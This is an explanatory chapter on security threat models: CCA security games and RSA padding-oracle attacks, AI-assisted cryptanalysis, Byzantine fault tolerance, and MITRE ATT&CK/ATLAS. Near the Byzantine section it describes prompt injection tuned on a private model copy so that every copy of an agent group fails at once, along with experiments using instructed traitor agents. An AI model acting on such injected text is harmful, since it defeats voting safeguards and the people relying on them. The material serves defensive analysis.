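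When the codebreakers had no crib, the Royal Air Force could supply one by laying mines at a location the codebreakers chose. German stations then sent encrypted warnings that named the location. In May 1942 American codebreakers used a similar method to check whether "AF" in Japanese messages meant Midway. They had the base there announce by unencrypted radio that its water plant had broken down, and a Japanese message soon reported that AF was short of water. Both are chosen-plaintext attacks, though weaker than the formal version, in which the attacker picks every letter.

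With public-key encryption nobody has to lay mines. Anyone can encrypt anything with the public key, so every attacker starts at the chosen-plaintext level.

### The indistinguishability game

Cryptographers turn each level into a game, which supplies the rules G in the general form of a security claim:

1. The defender generates a pair of keys and gives the attacker the public one.
2. The attacker picks two messages of equal length. At CCA1 and CCA2, the attacker can use the decryption oracle before choosing.
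3. The defender flips a coin, encrypts one of the two messages, and hands over the result. This is the target.
4. The attacker says which message it was. At CCA2, the attacker can keep using the oracle before answering, but can't submit the target itself.

Guessing blindly wins half the time, so the score measures improvement over a coin flip:

**Advantage = 2 × Pr[the attacker answers correctly] − 1**

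An attacker who is always right has an advantage of 1, and one who is right 51% of the time has an advantage of 0.02. A scheme passes if every attacker whose attack runs in reasonable (polynomial) time has a *negligible* advantage, one that shrinks faster than 1/k, 1/k², 1/k³ and so on as the key length k grows.

The game covers any leak about a message's contents. If a ciphertext revealed whether the message was an order to attack or to retreat, the attacker could submit one of each and win.

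### Textbook RSA

An attacker can win this game at every level against RSA without any additions. The owner of the key picks two primes, here 61 and 53, and publishes their product n = 3233 and an exponent e = 17. To encrypt the number m = 65, the sender computes c = m¹⁷ mod n, the remainder when 65¹⁷ is divided by 3233, which is 2790. The owner decrypts by raising c to a private exponent and again taking the remainder mod n. The private exponent is easy to compute from the two primes, so real keys use primes hundreds of digits long to keep anyone else from finding them.

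An attacker playing the game can offer the messages 65 and 66, encrypt 65 with the public key, and check whether the result matches the target. The attacker achieves an advantage of 1 without using an oracle. Any scheme that always encrypts a given message to the same ciphertext has this flaw.

With a decryption oracle, the attacker can also recover a message without having any idea what it says. Suppose the target is 2790:

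1. The attacker computes 2790 × 2¹⁷ mod 3233 = 3017.
2. The oracle accepts 3017, since it isn't the target, and returns 130.
3. The attacker halves 130 and gets 65.

This works because m¹⁷ × 2¹⁷ = (2m)¹⁷, so 3017 is the encryption of twice the message. A CCA1 attacker can't use this trick, because they lose access to the oracle before they receive 2790.

### Why one level does not imply the next

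A scheme that is secure at CCA2 is also secure at the levels below, since an attacker can ignore the decryption oracle. Bellare, Desai and colleagues (1998), in *Relations Among Notions of Security for Public-Key Encryption Schemes*, proved that security at a lower level does not guarantee security at a higher one. For each pair of levels, they took a scheme that is secure at the lower level and altered it so that it remained secure there but was insecure at the higher one.

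To separate CPA from CCA1, one can add a trapdoor to the decryption procedure so that it returns the private key when given a certain special string. Encryption is unchanged, so an attacker with only the public key is no better off, but one with a decryption oracle can get the private key in a single query. Bellare and colleagues proved a stronger result with a two-step version, in which the first query reveals a password and the second exchanges it for the key. Their altered scheme is still *non-malleable* against an attacker without an oracle, meaning that such an attacker can't turn a ciphertext into a different one with a related plaintext. An oracle is still useful against a scheme with this property, because the trapdoor queries don't need to be related to the target ciphertext.

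An even smaller change shows the difference between CCA1 and CCA2. Suppose the sender adds one random bit to the end of every ciphertext and the receiver ignores it. This doesn't help a CCA1 attacker, but a CCA2 attacker can flip the last bit of the target, submit the result for decryption as a new ciphertext, and receive the message.

The trapdoor is contrived, but the ignored bit is fairly close to real formats, which often have fields that receivers don't check. Bellare and colleagues also admitted that the CCA2 rules look artificial, because they assume someone would decrypt everything for an attacker except the one message that matters. They replied that a similar situation arises when computers use encryption to agree on a key, and that designers of larger protocols need a component that stays secure there. They recommended that "chosen-ciphertext attack" mean CCA2 from then on.

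### Padding

In practice, software adds *padding* to a message before applying RSA. In PKCS #1 v1.5, the standard format in the 1990s, a padded message consists of the bytes 0 and 2, at least eight random nonzero bytes, another 0 byte, and the message. The random bytes stop an attacker from encrypting a guess and comparing the result with the ciphertext. Simple doubling also fails, because the second byte becomes 4 or 5 and the receiver rejects the result.

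But the rejection also gives the attacker information. Bleichenbacher's 1998 paper *Chosen Ciphertext Attacks Against Protocols Based on the RSA Encryption Standard PKCS #1* showed how to decrypt a message using only a server's answers about whether messages are correctly padded. The attacker multiplies the hidden message by various numbers, as in the doubling trick, and notes which products the server accepts.

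The key from the last example is large enough to show how this works. Suppose a correctly padded message is any number from 200 to 299, and the attacker has intercepted the encryption of 265:

| Multiplier | Decrypted number (hidden from the attacker) | Server's answer | Remaining candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 2915 | error | 200–299 |
| 12 | 3180 | error | 200–299 |
| 13 | 212 | accepted | 265–271 |
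| 37 | 106 | error | 265–271 |
| 49 | 53 | error | 265–271 |
| 61 | 0 | error | 265–271 |
| 62 | 265 | accepted | 265 |

When the server accepts the multiplier 13, the attacker knows that 13m leaves a remainder between 200 and 299. Since m itself is between 200 and 299, 13m is between 2600 and 3887, so it must be 3233 plus the remainder. That puts 13m between 3433 and 3532, and m between 265 and 271. The attacker then picks multipliers for which another acceptance would narrow the range further. (Errors also rule out some candidates, but the method ignores them.)

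With a 1024-bit key, acceptances are much rarer. About one number in 65,536 starts with the right two bytes, and Bleichenbacher cautiously estimates that 18% of those pass the remaining checks, so the oracle accepts about one number in 360,000. The attack needs roughly three acceptances, or two if the target is itself a padded message. After that, the attacker can choose multipliers that halve the range about every 11 queries, so the remaining thousand or so halvings add about 11,000 queries. The total is around 2²⁰, or a million. In Bleichenbacher's tests with 512-bit and 1024-bit keys, against an oracle he wrote, the attack took between 300,000 and two million queries.

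### From theory to real servers

Before this, Bleichenbacher wrote, people often considered a chosen-ciphertext attack "only a theoretical weakness", because it seemed to require a machine that would return complete decryptions. SSL, the protocol that then protected web traffic, provided a close enough substitute, because a server that received a badly padded message sent an alert and closed the connection. Hal Finney checked three SSL servers and found that two gave the attacker the necessary information. One checked only the padding, while the other made more checks but sent different alerts depending on which check failed.

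These servers revealed one bit at a time instead of whole messages, so none was a full CCA2 oracle. CCA2 security was still the right requirement, because anyone who can get full decryptions can also check whether the padding is correct. A scheme that withstands the stronger oracle therefore also withstands the weaker one. A designer who had modeled only what servers were known to reveal in 1997 would probably have left the oracle out.

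Bleichenbacher recommended replacing the padding with a format called OAEP, which version 2 of PKCS #1 had adopted. OAEP scrambles the message with random bits so that, in practice, nobody can produce a valid ciphertext without already knowing its contents. The oracle then becomes useless, because attackers learn from it either what they already know or that the ciphertext is invalid.

SSL's successor, TLS, instead kept the old padding for two decades and required servers to hide their reaction to errors. Every programmer had to implement this correctly, and many didn't. In the ROBOT attack of 2017, according to the software company Paragon Initiative Enterprises, Hanno Böck and colleagues signed a message of their own with Facebook's private key, which was possible because RSA signs and decrypts with the same operation. In 2023, Hubert Kario's Marvin attack exploited servers that sent identical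 errors but whose response times differed slightly.

The current version, TLS 1.3, no longer uses RSA to transport keys, and *Crypto Groundhog Day* (2022) expresses hope that this will finally end these attacks on the web. Other software still uses the old padding, and attacks on it are still improving. *A Bleichenbacher bit-by-bit oracle attack from partial message knowledge* (2026) considers an attacker who knows the last three bytes of a message. Against one kind of leaky server, this attacker learns another bit with each query.

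### What current standards target

New standards aim for CCA2. The main one is ML-KEM, which NIST, the American standards agency, published in 2024. Two computers use it to agree on a secret key. It is *post-quantum*, meaning it should resist both quantum and ordinary computers. In its version of the game, the attacker receives a ciphertext and either the key inside it or a random key, and must say which key it was given.

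ML-KEM adds a check to a scheme that aims only for CPA security. The receiver decrypts the ciphertext, encrypts the result again, and compares the new ciphertext with the one it received. If the two differ, the receiver continues with a random-looking key instead of reporting an error, so an attacker like Bleichenbacher has no error message to observe.

The game still leaves things out:

- **Length.** The attacker's two messages must be equally long, so a scheme can pass while revealing how long a message is.
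- **Side channels.** The oracle returns an answer but not the time or electricity it took to compute. Some early software for Kyber, the design that became ML-KEM, used a division instruction whose running time depended on secret numbers. OAEP has a similar problem. If an implementation reveals at which stage decryption failed, an attacker needs far fewer queries than Bleichenbacher did.
- **Key misuse.** The game assumes that the owner uses the key only for this scheme. In the DROWN attack of 2016, up-to-date web servers became vulnerable because their owners used the same RSA key on servers that still accepted SSL 2.0, which acted as the oracle.

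### AI-assisted attacks in 2026

All of these levels assume that the underlying mathematical problem is hard. Anyone who can factor the RSA modulus n can compute the private key and needs no oracle. In September 2026, Stephen Weis used Anthropic's model Claude to adapt factoring software to graphics processors (GPUs). *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that factoring an 896-bit number then took ten days and about 30 GPU-years.

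In November, Google DeepMind presented two results on 1024-bit RSA, which Antipov (2026) describes in *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA*. One is a method for factoring many keys together using only the public keys. Preparation takes about as much work as breaking one key, and each key after that takes about a thirtieth as much. Breaking thirty keys would therefore take about as much work as breaking two does now. Nobody has implemented the method yet, and the savings are estimated from a mathematical model.

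The other result concerns forged signatures. The attacker can use a device that signs whatever raw numbers it receives, and the difficulty of forgery depends heavily on when the device is available. If it is still available after the attacker chooses what to forge, the doubling trick needs one query. DeepMind's agents worked on the harder case, the signing counterpart of CCA1, in which the attacker must make all the queries before choosing. They needed about four billion queries and computation equivalent to 391 years on a single processor core. Another group's experiment in September needed 1,380 years.

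Factoring the same key would take at least 500,000 core-years, so a forgery takes over a thousand times less computation with access to the device, although this access doesn't reveal the key. DeepMind used a simulated device, and a real one producing a thousand signatures a second would take 46 days to answer the queries. The attack fails if the device hashes messages itself. Antipov reports that neither result breaks 2048-bit keys in practice.

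AI has also found weaknesses in post-quantum designs. In July Anthropic reported that Claude had cut the work of breaking the smallest test version of HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, from about 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸. HAWK's designers withdrew it from NIST's selection process, according to Birch's *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (2026).

Anthropic's November results concern the mathematical problems behind ML-KEM and look much less damaging. The attacker would need a large quantum computer, and even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations would fall far short of breaking the smallest version, according to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of outside cryptographers. The attack is important because it means that enlarging one particular parameter would increase security much more slowly than designers had believed. ML-KEM keeps that parameter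 fixed at 256 and gets its higher security levels in another way. CIRG expects the attack to improve but still recommends moving to post-quantum encryption.

The most serious findings are the hardest to assign to a level of attack. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithm, key size or level of attack, and said that the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and didn't affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, had been briefed on a discovery and advised people to assume that it affects anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the two main families of public-key methods (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). Rumors that somebody has broken 2048-bit RSA remain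 unconfirmed.

The two companies say the weaknesses are in "the underlying mathematics". If that means an attacker can solve the hard problem itself, the attacker needs no oracle, and better padding won't help. Such an attack would also endanger messages already sent. The NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, warns in the advisory Tsai quotes that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to decrypt later. They need only ciphertexts and public keys to do this.

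## Byzantine faults in distributed systems

In the encryption games, the sender and receiver are honest and the attacker is a third party. The threat model for a service that runs on several computers also has to include an attacker who has taken over one of them. For example, a bank might keep its accounts on four *replicas*, machines that hold the same records, so that it can keep working when one breaks.

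A replica with a *crash fault* stops and sends nothing more, while one with a *Byzantine fault* may do anything, including sending one replica a balance of $100 and another a balance of zero.

Designers who allow for any behavior from a faulty component don't have to guess whether a cosmic ray, a bug or an intruder caused it, or what the intruder wants. They also don't depend on a list of known failures, which can go out of date. Wensley et al. (1978) wrote in *Design and Analysis of a Fault Tolerant Computer for Aircraft Control* that past research had concentrated on component failures that were mostly no longer relevant.

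The Byzantine fault model assumes that the attacker controls at most f of the n components, which are called faulty. In the general form of a security claim, C contains every way of controlling up to f components, including those in which the attacker coordinates them and knows the defenders' procedure. In the basic version, faulty components can't interfere with messages between the others, so this attacker has less power over the network than Dolev and Yao's.

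### Why three generals are too few

Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, describe generals camped around an enemy city who communicate by messenger. A commander sends the lieutenants an order, "attack" or "retreat". Some of the generals, possibly including the commander, are traitors. The loyal ones need a procedure that guarantees two things:

- All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
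- If the commander is loyal, they obey the commander's order.

In a computer system, the commander might be a sensor and the lieutenants the processors that read it. Engineers often have several processors do the same calculation and take a majority vote, but non-faulty processors get the same result only if they start from the same reading.

With three generals, a single traitor makes this impossible. Suppose Lieutenant 1 receives "attack" from the commander, but Lieutenant 2 reports having received "retreat". Either Lieutenant 2 is lying or the commander sent two different orders, and Lieutenant 1 can't tell which. Since the commander may be loyal, Lieutenant 1 has to attack. By the same reasoning, a loyal Lieutenant 2 who received "retreat" has to retreat. A traitorous commander can therefore make two loyal lieutenants obey different orders. (Lamport and colleagues warn that informal arguments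 like this one often go wrong, and refer readers to a rigorous proof.)

### Nine messages among four generals

A fourth general solves the problem. The commander sends an order to three lieutenants, each lieutenant passes it on to the other two, and each then obeys the majority of the three values received. Here are the nine messages when Lieutenant 3 (L3) is the traitor, and when the commander is:

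| Message | From | To | L3 is the traitor | The commander is the traitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Commander | L1 | attack | attack |
| 2 | Commander | L2 | attack | retreat |
| 3 | Commander | L3 | attack | attack |
| 4 | L1 | L2 | attack | attack |
| 5 | L1 | L3 | attack | attack |
| 6 | L2 | L1 | attack | retreat |
| 7 | L2 | L3 | attack | retreat |
| 8 | L3 | L1 | retreat | attack |
| 9 | L3 | L2 | retreat | attack |

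If L3 is the traitor, L1 and L2 each have two votes for "attack" whatever L3 sends, so they obey the loyal commander. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal and pass on exactly what they received, so they end up with the same three values and the same majority. A lieutenant counts a missing message as "retreat".

To handle f traitors among 3f + 1 generals, each lieutenant passes on the order by acting as commander in a smaller run of the procedure that handles f − 1 traitors. The number of messages grows quickly, from 9 with one traitor among four generals to 156 with two among seven and 3,609 with three among ten.

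A procedure of this kind needs **n ≥ 3f + 1** generals to tolerate f traitors. Suppose one could tolerate f traitors among only 3f generals. Three people could then run it by each simulating f generals. A single traitor among the three would corrupt only f of the simulated generals, so the three people could tolerate one traitor, which is impossible.

Signatures remove this bound, because a traitor can no longer misreport a loyal general's order. If three generals exchange signed orders and the commander's signature appears on both "attack" and "retreat", the lieutenants know the commander is the traitor and can follow a rule fixed in advance, such as retreating. Lamport and colleagues prove that signed messages allow agreement with any number of traitors. A system that votes on its processors' results still needs more honest processors than faulty ones (n ≥ 2f + 1).

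Signatures also make the cause of a fault matter again. Lamport and colleagues suggest guarding against random malfunctions with a simple signature that multiplies the message by a secret number, because a broken processor is unlikely to produce the right result by accident. If the fault could come from an intelligent attacker, the designer needs real cryptography, and C then includes only attackers who can't break it.

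### Networks without a time limit

The generals can tell when a message is missing because they know how long a messenger takes. In an *asynchronous* network, which has no limit on delays, a silent computer might have crashed or might just be slow. In 1985 Michael Fischer, Nancy Lynch and Michael Paterson proved that no deterministic procedure can guarantee agreement in such a network if even one computer might crash. For any such procedure, some pattern of delays keeps the group undecided forever.

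In 1999 Miguel Castro and Barbara Liskov published Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance (PBFT), which works around this result by splitting the guarantee in two. According to Dunham's *PBFT*, honest replicas never disagree (*safety*), but the system makes progress (*liveness*) only while the network delivers messages reasonably promptly.

One replica, the primary, gives each request a number and announces it. The replicas then exchange two rounds of messages, and in each round they wait for 2f + 1 matching votes, counting their own. If the primary stalls, the replicas replace it when a timer runs out. An attacker who delays messages can stop the service for as long as the delays last, but can't make honest replicas carry out different requests under the same number.

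The bound of 3f + 1 appears here too, for a different reason. A replica can't wait for more than n − f votes, because f replicas may never answer. Any two groups of n − f replicas have at least n − 2f members in common. An honest replica doesn't vote for two requests with the same number, so conflicting decisions are impossible if at least one common member is honest. That requires n − 2f > f, or n > 3f. With four replicas and one fault, any two groups of three share two members, and at least one of those is honest.

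### Byzantine faults without an attacker

On May 13, 2008, while a Space Shuttle was loading fuel, one of its four main computers began to disagree with the other three. Three seconds later a second one did too, and during troubleshooting the last two began to disagree with each other. All four were working properly. NASA's *System Agreement Failures* traces the problem to a cracked diode in a unit that sent them data. The crack distorted the signal, and some computers' receivers were sensitive enough to read bits that others missed. Four computers were enough to tolerate this fault, but the software for handling disagreements was designed incorrectly.

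Few engineers would have listed that diode as a danger. In *Murphy Was an Optimist*, Driscoll estimates that a mid-career designer has less than 5,000 hours of hands-on experience with real systems, while safety-critical systems often have to fail less than once in ten million hours, or even more rarely. A designer's feeling that something can't happen is therefore weak evidence.

When an Airbus A330 landed at Taipei in June 2020, all three primary flight control computers shut down, which disabled the thrust reversers and automatic brakes. The plane stopped about ten meters from the end of the runway. Each computer had two channels that checked each other, and the two had read different input values. In *What do Byzantine Generals and Airbus Airliners Have in Common?*, Daniels (2022) attributes the incident to the Byzantine generals problem.

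It isn't always clear which failures count as Byzantine. In November 2020, a half-broken network switch at Cloudflare cut off machine 1 in a cluster from machine 3, the leader, while machine 2 could still reach both. Machine 1 kept calling elections and voting for itself, machine 2 kept voting for machine 3, and the cluster stopped accepting changes. The switch recovered after six minutes, but the knock-on effects disrupted Cloudflare's dashboard and API for more than six and a half hours.

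Lianza and Snook called the incident a Byzantine failure in *A Byzantine failure in the real world*, then added a postscript accepting that "omission fault" would be more accurate. Messages had gone missing, but none were false, and systems can tolerate missing messages without full Byzantine protection. The original name still fits the definition in *Byzantine Fault Tolerance, from Theory to Reality* (Driscoll, Hall and colleagues, 2003), where a Byzantine fault is any fault that shows different symptoms to different observers.

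### Is it worth the cost?

Tolerating one crash takes three replicas, while tolerating one Byzantine fault usually takes four, with more messages and more complicated software. Lianza and Snook argue that a simple protocol with a known, rare weakness is often safer than one that programmers struggle to implement correctly. *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (2015), a commentary on Castro and Liskov's paper, compares the extra protection to securing the front door and leaving the windows open, since an attacker who already controls machines on the network may have easier ways to do damage.

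These reasons are good ones for a company that runs every replica itself, but they are much weaker for a *permissioned blockchain*, in which known organizations keep a shared ledger because none of them wants to trust another's copy. A member who lies to the others is an obvious threat there, and *The Bedrock of Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Amiri, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports extensive use of Byzantine protocols in such systems.

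Designers can also compromise by allowing for b Byzantine faults and c crashes. Replicas then wait for n − b − c votes, and the overlap argument gives n ≥ 3b + 2c + 1. Tolerating one Byzantine fault and two crashes takes eight replicas, compared with ten for three Byzantine faults.

### When faults come together

All of these bounds assume at most f faults, but replicas that share a weakness can fail together. Suppose each of four replicas has a 1% chance of being compromised this year. If the compromises are independent, the chance of two or more is about 0.06%. If all four replicas run the same software, an attacker who finds a flaw in one can use it against the rest, and the chance rises to 1%, the same as for a single machine.

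In an attack tree, a single leaf can satisfy every branch of the AND node "take over two replicas", such as stealing the password of an administrator who manages all the replicas. Shared weaknesses can also cause failures without an attacker. Prince reports in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* that a change to one database system's permissions triggered failures across the company's network.

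PBFT's developers tried to reduce both problems. Replicas can recover periodically, so the limit of f faulty replicas applies to each time window instead of the system's whole lifetime. This helps against an attacker who takes over machines slowly, but not against one who takes them over all at once. For shared bugs, Dunham points to BASE, a follow-up that lets replicas run different programs.

In the 1980s, Knight and Leveson tested whether different programs fail independently, and reported the experiment in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two universities worked from one specification to write 27 programs that decide whether to launch an interceptor at a possible missile. They were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment, and then ran on a million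 more.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of the tests. But two or more failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the 126 expected if they failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. Some mistakes came from the same misunderstanding. For example, more than one programmer checked whether three points lie on a line by looking for an angle of zero and forgot that 180 degrees also counts. Programs from different universities also failed together, and the most experienced real-time programmer's version shared several faults with others.

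Writing several versions of a program still reduced failures in Knight and Leveson's experiment, and they did not conclude that the technique is useless. A program picked at random failed about 700 times in a million. Among three programs picked at random, at least two failed together about 37 times in a million on average, compared with about one if failures had been independent. A majority vote among three versions therefore made failures roughly 19 times rarer, a much smaller improvement than independent failures would have given.

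An attacker would benefit more from the shared faults than these averages suggest, because the tests used random inputs, whereas an attacker can choose them. One input that makes most of the versions fail is enough, even if it would rarely occur by chance. The experiment used student programmers and one small problem, so the exact ratios may not hold for other software.

### Copies of one language model

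Researchers have begun to test groups of AI agents, which often run on copies of a single language model, on the generals' problem. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents with no preferred outcome to settle on a whole number between 0 and 50. Even with no traitors, only 41.6% of 600 runs ended in valid agreement. The larger of the two models, Qwen3-14B, did better than the smaller one (67.4% against 15.8%), and it improved when its instructions didn't mention possible traitors. When the researchers added traitors to groups running on the larger model, most failures were runs that never finished rather than agreements on a bad number.

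Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, ran a similar game with Llama-3.2-3B. With two traitors among 17 agents, far below the theoretical limit, the agents reached agreement in between zero and eight of ten runs, depending on how random the model's output was. They then added a filter from the classical literature that discards the highest and lowest proposals, as many from each end as there are traitors. With the filter, all ten runs succeeded at every randomness setting.

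These failures don't contradict the theorems, which prove that a suitable procedure exists but not that agents will find it when asked to agree. The models were also small, so the results are weak evidence of how today's strongest models would perform. The filter's success should be discounted somewhat too, because the traitors were instructed to push toward extreme values, which the filter removes, and didn't know about the filter. Anand and Pappas acknowledge that a cleverer traitor could stay within the range of values the honest agents propose.

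Neither experiment tests whether copies of a model fail independently, because the researchers chose how many agents would be traitors. Other work also assumes a limit on the number of faulty agents. The method in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025) withstands attacks if most of the agents scoring the answers are honest. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) treats weak agents as faulty and measures how often the majority is right. If the agents share a mistaken belief, the majority will be wrong.

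Without a direct measurement, it seems safest to count copies of one model as one component against a deliberate attack, because they have the same weights and so are identical software. Randomness in their output makes some errors vary from copy to copy, and voting can remove those. But an attacker who can run the same model privately can keep rewriting a prompt injection until it works almost every time, then put it where all the copies will read it, taking the number of faulty components f from zero to n in one step.

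Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun generating many versions of a program now that language models have made each one cheap. If a single model writes all the versions, there is even less reason to expect them to fail independently than there was for the programs written by 27 different students in Knight and Leveson's experiment. Using different models might help, but only a similar experiment can show by how much.

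## Catalogs of observed attacks versus capability models

The Byzantine fault model is a *capability model*, which derives possible attacks from the attacker's access and resources, whether or not anyone has tried them. Many security teams start instead from a catalog of past attacks on other organizations.

### How ATT&CK is built

The best-known catalog is ATT&CK, which the American nonprofit MITRE maintains. It sorts attacks into three levels:

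- A *tactic* is something the attacker wants at some stage of an intrusion, such as avoiding detection.
- A *technique* is a way to get it, such as erasing traces. ATT&CK calls this one Indicator Removal and gives it the number T1070.
- A *procedure* is one concrete way of carrying out the technique, such as running the Windows program wevtutil to clear the computer's logs.

The evidence in ATT&CK comes from public reports of intrusions. MITRE's staff read the reports and match the attackers' actions to techniques (Schechter, Ballard and colleagues, 2024, *Threat Modeling with ATT&CK*). Each technique's page links to the groups and software associated with it.

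Version 20 of MITRE ATT&CK came out on October 13, 2026. For company networks, MITRE's *Updates* (2026) lists 15 tactics, 227 techniques, 479 sub-techniques, 178 attacker groups, 842 pieces of software and 57 campaigns. Phones and industrial control systems have separate matrices, with 78 techniques each. The additions include attacks on American water utilities, an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems, and several techniques that involve AI.

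New versions of ATT&CK can change the meaning of older claims. In April 2026, version 19 split the tactic Defense Evasion into Stealth and Defense Impairment. The maintainers of Sigma, a public collection of detection rules, then relabeled their rules in a single batch, according to *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026). New techniques matter more than new names, because a product that detected all 191 techniques in version 11, from 2022, would cover at most 84% of the 227 in version 20.

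### The Cyber Kill Chain and ATLAS

In 2011 the defense company Lockheed Martin published the Cyber Kill Chain, which divides an intrusion into seven steps: reconnaissance, weaponization (preparing the malicious file), delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control, and actions on objectives. Blocking any step stops the attack, so the whole intrusion is a sequential AND node in an attack tree. ATT&CK's tactics resemble these steps, but attackers can skip, repeat or reorder the tactics.

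MITRE ATLAS applies ATT&CK's format to attacks on AI systems. Its May 2026 release had 16 tactics, about 101 techniques and 57 case studies, according to CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*. Fourteen tactics come from ATT&CK, and the other two are getting access to a model and preparing an attack on it. In one case from 2020, Microsoft's own testers targeted a model that approved requests for cloud resources. They queried it until they could build a working copy, found inputs that the copy mishandled, and used them to make the real model approve requests it should have refused.

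Those attackers were employees running a test, so ATLAS includes tests as well as attacks by criminals and spies. It separates the two with a maturity label on each technique, which MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines. "Feasible" means the technique has worked in research, "Demonstrated" means it has worked in a test on a realistic system, and "Realized" means a real attacker has used it in an incident.

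The labels aren't always reliable. In the July 2026 data from MITRE (2026), phishing with deepfakes is labeled only "Feasible", although the same entry describes extensive criminal campaigns and cites a report of a $25 million loss at the engineering firm Arup.

### From an intrusion to detection priorities

Ray is software that spreads AI work across many machines. Its interface for submitting jobs did not check whether the sender was authorized, and security scans left this out because people disagreed about whether it was a flaw or a feature. Unknown attackers exploited the missing check for seven months, in an intrusion known as ShadowRay. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2024), a research group at MITRE, reports an estimate that the hijacked machines and computing time cost users almost $1 billion.

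Here is how the steps fit into the matrix, with signs a defender could look for:

| What the attackers did | Tactic | Possible sign |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the open job interface | Initial Access | connections to it from outside the company |
| Ran their own jobs | Execution | jobs that no employee submitted |
| Took sensitive information | Exfiltration | unusual transfers out of the network |
| Mined cryptocurrency | Impact | busy processors with no work scheduled |

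Defenders can't watch for every technique, so the next step is to count how often attackers use each one. *A Decade of Healthcare Cyber Threats* (2026) sorts 333 techniques into three priority tiers. The top tier includes techniques used by at least ten entities, such as hacking groups, or by at least six if ATT&CK lists no more than two data sources for detecting the technique. It also includes techniques linked to flaws that ransomware gangs are known to exploit. The second tier takes the remaining techniques with three to nine users, and the third takes the rest. A technique with seven users and no ransomware link would therefore be in the top tier if it had one data source, but in the second if it had five.

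ATT&CK retired its data sources in version 18, so anyone applying this rule to the current version needs a substitute for that count.

### The case for catalogs

Ranking attacks by how often attackers use them directs limited staff time toward attacks that actually happen. STRIDE can't provide this ranking because its categories don't indicate which threats are common. Without evidence of which attacks are common, marketing can influence security budgets. According to *Threat Modeling for Enterprise Cybersecurity Architecture* (2022), executives choosing security tools for whole organizations have traditionally relied mainly on marketing pressure.

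Claims to detect the techniques in a catalog are also easy to test. If a company says it can detect log clearing with wevtutil, a tester can run the command and see whether an alarm goes off. After a break-in, investigators can check which of the attacker's techniques the company had claimed to detect. Claims about RAND's tiers are hard to refute because testing them requires an estimate of the attacker's budget, which neither of these tests needs.

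### What detection products cover

Many buyers turn this into a single number, the share of ATT&CK techniques for which a product has at least one rule. In a 2020 survey, 57% of security professionals said they used ATT&CK to judge the products they had deployed. Virkud, Inam and colleagues, in *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?*, checked what the number means by analyzing the rules of three commercial products and Sigma as they stood in October 2022:

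| Rules | Labeled rules | Techniques covered (of 191) | Counting only high-risk rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon Black | 867 | 55% | no risk scores |
| Splunk | 911 | 52% | 25% |
| Elastic | 473 | 48% | 26% |
| Sigma | 2,195 | 79% | no risk scores |

The last column matters because analysts with too many alerts tend to look at the high-risk ones first. Carbon Black rates severity instead of risk, and its coverage fell only to 46% when the researchers counted just its high-severity rules.

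Fifty-three techniques had no rule in any of the commercial products, often for good reason. The researchers judged the suggested detection methods for 21 of them ineffective, in many cases because ordinary activity would set off false alarms. Others happen where the products can't observe them, as when an attacker studies a company's social media pages. A vendor could raise its score by writing rules for these techniques anyway, but its customers might be worse off.

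The labels are also inconsistent. Virkud and colleagues found 37 specific threats, such as particular malicious programs, that at least two of the commercial products had dedicated rules for. The products often assigned different techniques to the same threat, and several labels could be equally valid. Two products can therefore differ in coverage while catching the same attacks. The researchers conclude that coverage is a poor measure of how well a product detects attacks, which seems right.

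### One rule, one form of a technique

A technique also counts as covered when a rule catches only one procedure for it. Carbon Black's rule for wevtutil is labeled T1070, but an intruder can clear logs with other tools, and T1070 also includes deleting files and changing their timestamps. The rule ignores commands that contain either of two strings found in legitimate use, which gives the intruder another way around it. *The Exclusion Ratchet* finds that such exceptions accumulate in public rules and tend to stay there.

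Incomplete detection rules are still useful because an intruder must complete many steps. Suppose a product has rules for half of all techniques, and each rule catches a quarter of the ways to carry out its technique. A single step then has a 12.5% chance of raising an alarm, but an intrusion with ten independent steps has about a 74% chance of raising at least one.

That calculation assumes the attacker doesn't know the detection rules. Splunk, Elastic and Sigma publish theirs, so a careful attacker can read them and pick steps that no rule matches.

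Software can write some of the missing rules. *Automated Rule Mutation for Emerging Attack Variants using Infrastructure-Aware Technique Proximity* (2026) presents a system that uses an existing Sigma rule to generate rules for related forms of the attack. About 92% of the new rules detected the original behavior despite changes in technique. The system takes its attack commands from Atomic Red Team, a public library of tests, so it extends coverage mainly to variants that are already documented.

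The catalog itself has gaps that a better set of rules wouldn't fix. An attack enters ATT&CK only after somebody detects it and publishes a report. Attackers who are good at hiding, such as the best-resourced states, are therefore underrepresented. Counts of how many groups use a technique include only the groups that were caught using it.

### The case for capability models, and its cost

A capability model can cover attacks that nobody has reported. For example, encryption that met the CCA2 standard already resisted Bleichenbacher's padding attack when the attack was new in 1998. In the more ordinary case of ShadowRay, one could tell from how Ray worked that anyone who could reach its interface could run any program on its machines, which is alarming whether one calls it a flaw or a feature.

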